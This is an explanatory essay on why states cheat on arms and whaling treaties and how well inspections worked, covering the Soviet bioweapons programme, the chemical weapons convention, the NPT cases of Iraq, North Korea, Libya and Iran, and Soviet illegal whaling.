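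In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. A party to the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Foreign scientists did not get to the city until 1992, when they worked out that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

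### What Soviet leaders expected to gain

The Soviet decision documents are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the motives from interviews with former weapons scientists and from studies of how the Soviet military chose its weapons. Much of the account is therefore inference.

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was producing so little that the military considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology had also fallen behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering and presented it as a source of new weapons. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs,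 but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, though nearly all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential promoter. Private gain therefore helped to revive the programme, though scientists gained laboratories and budgets rather than income from sales.

Soviet generals were interested in biological weapons for strategic reasons. They expected a nuclear war to leave the Soviet Union in worse shape than the United States, and thought a plague or smallpox epidemic among the American survivors might offset that disadvantage. In a more limited war, a disease that disabled the defenders of a port or airfield would leave the buildings intact for Soviet troops. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, whose population was too large for Soviet conventional forces to match.

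Leitenberg's findings make the American part of this plan look unrealistic. The Soviet military developed spray tanks and small bombs for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. But Europe and China were within reach. The ban may even have made cheating more attractive, since countries that had given up biological weapons had less reason to prepare defences against them.

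Soviet weapons scientists also heard from the KGB that the United States was cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were supposed to be switching to cancer research. The switch had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged such suspicions. The FBI and the army had fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that a secret programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

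It is unclear how much damage the messages did. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the programme that the false messages may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the messages had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, because the messages could have expanded the anthrax work without affecting the decision to violate the convention.

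Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officers knew that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American threats to win funding for weapons. Inspections in the United States might have helped any sceptics in Moscow, though probably not much. Supporters of the Soviet programme could still have argued that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a visit to an old army laboratory could not have disproved.

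### Caught but not punished

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

The chance of detection, p, had in effect risen to one, yet the programme continued. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying its existence to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. The convention set no penalty for a violation, and both governments wanted Gorbachev's help with nuclear arms cuts and German reunification. The loss from being caught, L, was therefore too small for detection to matter much.

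Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. That September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks on the visits until all sides gave up in 1996. Three military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin Russia again claims that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

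The United States and the European Union gained access to some of the other sites by paying to convert plants that had belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry. Leitenberg reports that the resulting visits gave assurance that the plants were doing legitimate civilian work. Biopreparat had lost more than half of its scientific staff after the Soviet collapse and needed new business, while the military laboratories still had the army's support.

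### How chemical firms came to accept inspectors

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare plants that make or use more than set amounts of certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that such an inspection can start within 12 hours of notice and that the accused state cannot refuse it.

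The chemical weapons ban's checks are strictest for chemicals with the fewest civilian uses. At a hearing in April 1997, Joe Biden, then a senator, gave estimates of how many American sites or companies each rule would affect (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

| Type of chemical | Amount that triggers the rules | American sites or companies covered |
|---|---|---|
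| Weapons and direct ingredients with almost no civilian use (Schedule 1) | Very small | 11 |
| Direct ingredients with limited civilian use (Schedule 2) | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Indirect ingredients with wide civilian use (Schedule 3) | 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

Most companies in the last row only had to fill in a short form once a year. The US Commerce Department expected routine inspections at about 40 commercial sites annually.

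Chemical companies didn't sell the banned weapons, so the treaty cost them no sales, but they worried about their trade secrets. Frederick Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that protecting confidential information had been the industry's top priority. The association, whose members had more than 90 percent of American capacity for making basic chemicals, had worked on the treaty for close to twenty years. It helped draft the reporting and inspection rules and then tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to a White House fact sheet republished in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Governments also ran trial inspections, and the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, drew on them to suggest improvements to the draft treaty.

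The main safeguard for routine visits is a "facility agreement", which sets out in advance what inspectors may see at a plant. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, feared that a visitor could copy its process just by seeing its equipment layout and operating temperatures. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that the company could identify what it wanted to hide, and the agreement would keep inspectors away from it. The inspectors needed only enough evidence to show that the plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. In a challenge inspection, the host government negotiates access on the spot, which the treaty calls "managed access".

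Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, thought these protections could not work. In a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant, her colleagues had analysed samples and learned the secret ingredients and much about how the plant combined them. She said even a decontaminated instrument could retain enough residue to reveal such secrets. When the United States joined the convention, it barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis, and a 1998 law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These rules protected American secrets but gave other countries an excuse to restrict inspectors.

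Staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have cost the American chemical industry export sales. The convention restricts trade in the listed chemicals with non-parties, as the Montreal Protocol does for CFCs. It barred sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties from 2000, and it requires a certificate that they will use Schedule 3 chemicals peacefully. The United States had insisted on trade penalties during the negotiations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that these would put $500 million to $600 million of its members' annual trade at risk. That was small beside the industry's $60 billion of exports, but enough to worry the firms that would lose it. Enough other countries had ratified for the convention to take effect on 29 April 1997 even without the United States, and the Senate approved it five days before that date.

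The trade penalties explain the industry's urgency in 1997 better than they explain its original support, which began much earlier. Webber pointed out that American companies already faced the world's toughest controls on exporting weapons ingredients, and that the treaty would hold other countries to similar standards. DuPont had likewise wanted CFC rules that also bound its foreign rivals. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who opposed the treaty, argued that it would also help to keep out new competitors, because big companies could cope with the paperwork more easily than small ones. This is less convincing because most small firms had only a short form to fill in.

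### What the inspectors achieved

By July 2023 the eight countries that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed their entire declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, and the OPCW had verified the destruction. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

This is an excellent record of compliance, but it is harder to know how much of it was due to the inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the American think tank CNAS, observes that many successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. The Soviet general Andrian Danilevich said that nuclear weapons had reduced chemical ones to a secondary role. In 1985, eight years before governments signed the convention, the US Congress ordered the army to start destroying its old chemical stocks.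 CNAS thinks chemical weapons keep some military value, since even the threat of them makes enemy troops fight in gas masks. But the countries with the largest stocks seem to have had little use for them.

Syria had a use for chemical weapons. It joined the ban in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that a country may lawfully own, so destroying the declared stocks could not have prevented the chlorine attacks. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria from harsher ones.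 After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let the OPCW in to look for what remained.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2017. The next year, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar poison. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. Inspectors who check whether a factory makes tonnes of a chemical are unlikely to find a laboratory that makes a few grams. In 2024, the American government also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a fumigant that strawberry growers use, against Ukrainian troops.

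The world learned of these attacks because people were hurt, and the OPCW's laboratories then identified the poisons. Routine inspections did not reveal the attacks. The inspections may still have deterred parties from building large secret factories. No party is known to have built one since the convention took effect, but deterrence leaves no evidence. Challenge inspections are even harder to judge, because no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

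### Why the biological talks collapsed

In 1995 the parties to the biological weapons convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add checks like those in the chemical weapons convention. By 2001 the chairman had turned a heavily disputed 343-page draft into a 218-page compromise. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, it would have required countries to declare the sites easiest to divert to weapons, and allowed random visits to check the declarations and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the text even with changes. *The Power of Prevention* (2001) reports that no other country rejected it. But the talks required consensus, so the American refusal was enough to block the protocol.

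Wasil and colleagues attribute the refusal to concern about proprietary information. Drug companies had a lot to protect. Mahley explained in a speech (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001) that a plant's capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. Microbes also reproduce, so a few stolen cells on a glove might be enough to copy a valuable strain.

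In 1994 Russian inspectors visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, in return for American and British visits to Russian sites. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made drug firms more reluctant to accept foreign inspectors. The firms pressed for tight limits on access and favoured a "green light" rule, under which an investigation would go ahead only if three-quarters of a council of member states voted for it. Other countries wanted a "red light" rule, under which it would go ahead unless three-quarters voted to stop it. In a council of 41 members, like the OPCW's, three-quarters means 31 votes, so eleven members would be enough to block an investigation under the green light rule or to let one proceed under the red light rule.

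But the drug industry did not oppose inspections on principle. Its main American associations endorsed the chemical convention in 1997. This was easy for them because the treaty exempts plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes. Later, more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers helped CSIS, a Washington think tank, design trial inspections for the biological convention. With more time, drug companies might have played the part chemical companies had.

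The threat of trade restrictions, however, created less urgency over the biological protocol than over the chemical convention. Such a threat can push a country to join a treaty only if the treaty can take effect without that country. The chemical convention would have gone ahead even if the Senate had rejected it, leaving American exporters outside it and subject to its trade restrictions. The biological protocol would not have taken effect without the United States, so there would have been no members to restrict trade with anyone.

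In USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that the drug lobby had decided the matter. He would have denied it either way, but his main argument was serious. Ingredients for chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, so making them requires recognisable equipment, and only a limited number of plants can do it economically. Finding an undeclared plant of this kind is therefore suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said it changed constantly. The protocol would have covered a nearly random selection of these sites, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of the covered sites. Most visits would also have been to countries with big biotechnology industries, which he thought were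 the least likely to cheat.

This is a good argument against random visits, but a weaker one against investigations of a suspicious site, such as the plant in Sverdlovsk, because an investigator with a specific lead doesn't need a complete list of laboratories. Mahley conceded that such investigations might have some value, though not in the protocol's form. If difficult verification had been the only problem, the United States could have proposed a treaty with investigations alone. It proposed no replacement that day, but promised other ideas by November.

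The United States may not have wanted investigations because they could have reached its defence laboratories. Mahley said that it had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. In September 2001 American journalists revealed some of its secret work. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered both projects defensive and legal. The Soviet Union had also described its weapons work as defence, and a foreign inspector might have disagreed with the American officials.

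The drug companies probably did more to weaken the draft protocol than to defeat it. Their demands for limits on access made it easier to argue that the protocol would not catch violators, but the Pentagon and the CIA had their own reasons to object. Some other countries' delegations also made agreement harder because they wanted to remove the protection of business secrets from the text and abolish the export controls that richer countries coordinated among themselves. Jez Littlewood, a British academic who wrote an insider's account of the talks, calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure, but Tucker, reviewing the book in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, notes that the blame was widely shared.

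The convention still has no inspectors. In 2002 the parties agreed to hold annual meetings but left verification unresolved, according to the Arms Control Association. A working group has been discussing it again in a four-year process. By September 2026 the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report, and countries still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of biological materials (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)). When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations go to a conference of all the parties in 2027.

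## What held most states back from nuclear weapons, and why did some try in secret?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties to acquire them. Unlike the biological weapons ban, the NPT has had inspectors from the start, but Iraq, North Korea and Libya all pursued nuclear weapons in secret while they were parties.

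Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once expected. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). But Kennedy's prediction is poor evidence of what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many governments may never have wanted a bomb, and others had American protection.

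### The bargain

Ireland and other countries had called for such a treaty since the 1950s, but Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves. Parties without nuclear weapons must accept "safeguards", which means they declare their nuclear material and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none is missing. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Still, only five countries are outside the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea left.

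Civilian nuclear technology is an awkward inducement, because learning to run reactors also brings a country closer to being able to make a bomb. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of the inspection system. The technology also cannot explain why most parties joined the treaty, since only about thirty countries operate nuclear power stations.

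For a country that fears attack, an ally with nuclear weapons is the closest substitute for having its own. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary. These promises are separate from the NPT, but they raise A, the payoff from the lawful alternative.

A falls again if the ally looks unreliable. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block loans for a power reactor and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French purchase in early 1976.

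The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of American sanctions worked mostly by deterring states from ever starting a nuclear weapons programme. States that depended on the United States had too much to lose. Since the late 1970s, only isolated regimes have tried, and they are the hardest to punish. Sanctions therefore look ineffective, because the United States imposes them only on states that the threat failed to deter. Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book on the subject for ISSF found it convincing. If Miller is right, some of the restraint usually credited to the treaty was due to American pressure.

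### Did the treaty itself reduce weapons programmes?

The statistical evidence on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation is mixed. Of the thirteen studies covered in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among the treaty's members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A government with no interest in the bomb gives up nothing by signing. Another may want a bomb but sign under pressure from its allies, and inspections then make it harder to build one. The treaty restrains only the second kind of government, which has good reason to hide what it wants, so the data can't show which members were restrained.

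Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then matched members with similar non-members. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent a year for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If those risks stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of the members.

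Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If leaders who secretly wanted a bomb tended not to join the treaty, matching would overstate the treaty's effect, because those who joined were already less interested in a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore seems likely to have had some effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain. There have been few weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when some began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings.

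Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the treaty and related rules discourage countries from starting weapons programmes but make those that already have one less likely to give it up. One possible reason is that only the most determined governments start a programme despite the rules.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. At the time, inspectors in practice checked only the material and sites a country had declared. About twice a year they visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and confirmed that Iraq's declared reactor fuel was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq expanded the programme after Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981.

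After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to turn its declared fuel into a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. They would certainly have noticed the missing fuel, but perhaps not for months. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the plan. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, but Iraq might have done so if it had not invaded Kuwait.

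The ceasefire gave inspectors much greater powers in Iraq, and they soon uncovered a secret programme that had employed thousands of people. The IAEA then tightened its monitoring of other countries. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites, and the agency began using satellite images and intelligence from member states. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a country declares more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places, often at a day's notice. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

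### Paying North Korea to stop

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, saying they were military. The next month it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

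In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor them. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, which an international consortium would build for more than $4 billion. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' cost.

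The aid was better timed than Britain's payment to Spain for ending the slave trade. The oil arrived in instalments, and the consortium would not deliver the main nuclear parts of the reactors until inspectors had accounted for the old plutonium. Yongbyon stayed shut for eight years, with inspectors there to confirm it.

North Korea secretly acquired equipment to enrich uranium, some of it from Pakistan. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said its diplomats had admitted the programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped its oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without ever joining the NPT, so North Korea is the only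 country to have developed the bomb in violation of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation*.

North Korea had complaints too. The oil was often late, and the consortium had only just begun pouring concrete for reactors that were due in 2003. But North Korea seems to have started buying enrichment equipment in the 1990s, when it could still have hoped to get the reactors. Payment kept the facilities at Yongbyon closed, where inspectors would have noticed a restart immediately, but it didn't prevent secret work where nobody was inspecting. Once the donors had stopped the oil, they had little else to threaten North Korea with.

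### The Khan network and Libya

The equipment from Pakistan came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took designs and supplier names back to Pakistan. There he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, using many parts from European firms. From the late 1980s, he and his partners offered similar goods to other countries. The prices come mainly from Malaysian police, Iraqi documents and investigators' estimates.

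| Customer | Goods | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990 | Offer of a bomb design and help with buying parts | $5 million in advance, plus 10 percent commission |
| Iran, mid-1990s | Two containers of used enrichment equipment | About $3 million |
| North Korea, 1990s | Enrichment equipment | Disputed; perhaps partly missile technology |
| Libya, 1997–2003 | An enrichment plant, uranium and bomb drawings, only partly delivered | At least $100 million |

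Iraq suspected a trap and had not accepted the offer when war broke out. Khan's partner B. S. A. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran paid in cash, which arrived in two briefcases.

Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, spread the Libyan order across several countries. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted this. Tradefin, a South African engineering firm, built equipment that filled eleven shipping containers. Swiss, German and Turkish businessmen supplied other parts or expertise.

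Splitting up the order made each part look like ordinary industrial work, which lowered the chance of detection. Suppliers also didn't have to know what they were making, and a penalty can't deter a company that doesn't know it is breaking a ban. Malaysia's government had promised not to seek nuclear weapons, but it had few controls on what its machine shops exported.

American and British intelligence agencies, which had followed Khan for years, eventually exposed the network. The CIA recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan maintained that Khan had acted alone for money, but it never let foreign investigators question him. He probably could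 not have sent heavy equipment to North Korea without the army's help.

Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted several of Khan's associates, though few spent long in prison. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to outlaw such trade and control its exports. The order helped close the gap between what governments had promised and what their companies could do.

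Libya had been a party to the NPT since 1975. It had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons in March 2003, and the seizure of the ship made its nuclear programme much harder to deny. That December Libya announced that it would give the programme up, and American aircraft soon removed the most sensitive equipment. The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Some former officials gave more credit to years of negotiations over sanctions, which the United Nations lifted in September 2003 and the United States mostly lifted in 2004.

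Libya gave up little when it agreed to end its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, because much of the equipment was still in crates and the country was probably years from a bomb. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Western governments could reward Libya with trade, but they could not credibly promise never to attack it.

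### Why states refuse thorough inspections

The secret work in Iraq and North Korea took place where inspectors couldn't go. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that requiring wider access often makes a deal impossible. Inspections good enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets that the other side could use in a war.

In their model, a state that has agreed not to arm considers doing so in secret. Its attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ (lambda). Success is worth G, compared with what the state would get if the other side caught it, and trying costs k. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability τ (tau). The state loses the deal's reward, R, if the other side detects the attempt or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the state complies when

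[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k.

Suppose λ = 0.1, G = 100, k = 2 and R = 20. The temptation is then 8, and τ must be at least one third. A state with more nuclear expertise might have a λ of 0.2, which raises the temptation to 18 and the minimum τ to 0.875.

Inspectors with unlimited access could reach either figure. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of cheating as soon as it began, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until then.

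But inspections reveal other things, so there is also a limit to how much access a state can safely allow. Suppose that above a τ of 0.6, the inspecting side would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement is then still possible with the less expert state but not with the more expert one.

The theory helps explain why so many countries accept NPT inspections. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few, and usually unrelated to other military secrets. A ban on turning the material into weapons would be harder to check, since that work could take place on almost any military base. If both sides trust the IAEA, it can also act as a neutral third party that reports only whether a country is complying.

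Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern elsewhere. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. Spying couldn't detect small excesses in a warship's size. Coe and Vaynman treat these as unimportant, though the Atago reportedly exceeded its limit by 20 percent, which was not trivial. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of mobile missiles only after they dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time. They settled on narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

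Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's main example. It had stopped its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organisation, which had hidden the weapons and guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

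This explains the obstruction well, but Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq had not feared for its secrets, which is doubtful. From November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors into the palaces. They found no active weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. A few months of access is less reassuring than permanent access, but Washington had also wanted Saddam gone since the 1990s, whatever the inspectors found. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more general point that verification matters only once both sides want a deal. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

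North Korea is a harder test of the theory. In 1993 it refused to open two military sites to inspectors, perhaps to protect military secrets, but the refusal also hid evidence about its plutonium. A state may turn inspectors away because it is cheating or because it fears spies, so a refusal alone doesn't reveal the reason. Libya let foreign experts in and NATO later attacked it, but nothing suggests that NATO needed what the experts had learned.

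### Iran in 2026

Iran is the current test of whether a state will keep admitting inspectors when it fears attack. An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection of its nuclear plants in return for sanctions relief. Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal provided no monitoring of military bases, where inspectors might have found useful targets for a future attack. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to the limits at first and then gradually abandoned them.

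In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency last estimated Iran's highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026), and it no longer knows where the material is. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attack (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the bombing began.

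Iran cites security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear work as reasons for keeping inspectors out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Fear of another attack is a plausible motive, but so is a wish to hide the uranium. In June 2026, after a preliminary agreement to end the war, the IAEA expected to resume inspections (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By November, its inspectors had still not seen any of the bombed sites.

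Iran remains a party to the NPT. In September a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw, and in November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026)). But another member of the committee said in September that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). He thought Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because even talking about withdrawal before then could harm the country.

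## Did observers stop illegal whaling?

Inspectors missed secret work in Iraq and North Korea because they couldn't go where it was happening. Whaling is easier to watch, since an observer can live on the ship and count the carcasses. The Soviet Union ran a huge illegal hunt from 1948, and foreign observers joined its fleets in 1972. Some true catch records survive from before and after the observers arrived, so researchers can compare how the fleets behaved.

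Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in 1946. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which runs it, limited the yearly catch, the hunting season and the size of whales that ships could take. It also banned killing calves, nursing mothers and the rarest species. It counted the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, quantities that gave about the same amount of oil. Because fleets could fill their units with any permitted species, the limit did little to protect a species that was becoming scarce. Each factory ship, which processed the whales that smaller boats killed, carried an inspector from its own country.

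### Why Soviet crews broke the rules

*The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, an article in Pacific Standard, calls the Soviet hunt perplexing because it lacked the profit motive behind most environmental crimes. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that the Soviet Union spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as it would have paid to buy it. But they relied on the false catch figures, and Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, partly because the state set its own prices. Some internal reports described the big fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s.

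The crews had good reason to kill more whales, whatever the country earned. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes their pay system, drawing on secret reports and interviews with former whalers. State planners gave each fleet a production target, and crews earned a bonus of 25 percent of their salary for meeting it and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. A good year often raised the next target. In 1961–62, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 142,000, so its next target was 138,150. The planners counted the weight of the whales caught, not of the meat and oil, so even a rotten carcass thrown overboard counted toward the bonus.

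As whales became scarce, fleets could no longer meet their targets legally. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales, 73 percent of them illegally, and still missed its target. Two years later, officials sent the fleet two telegrams at the same time, calling further illegal catches unacceptable in one and suggesting in the other that 12,000 tons be added to the target.

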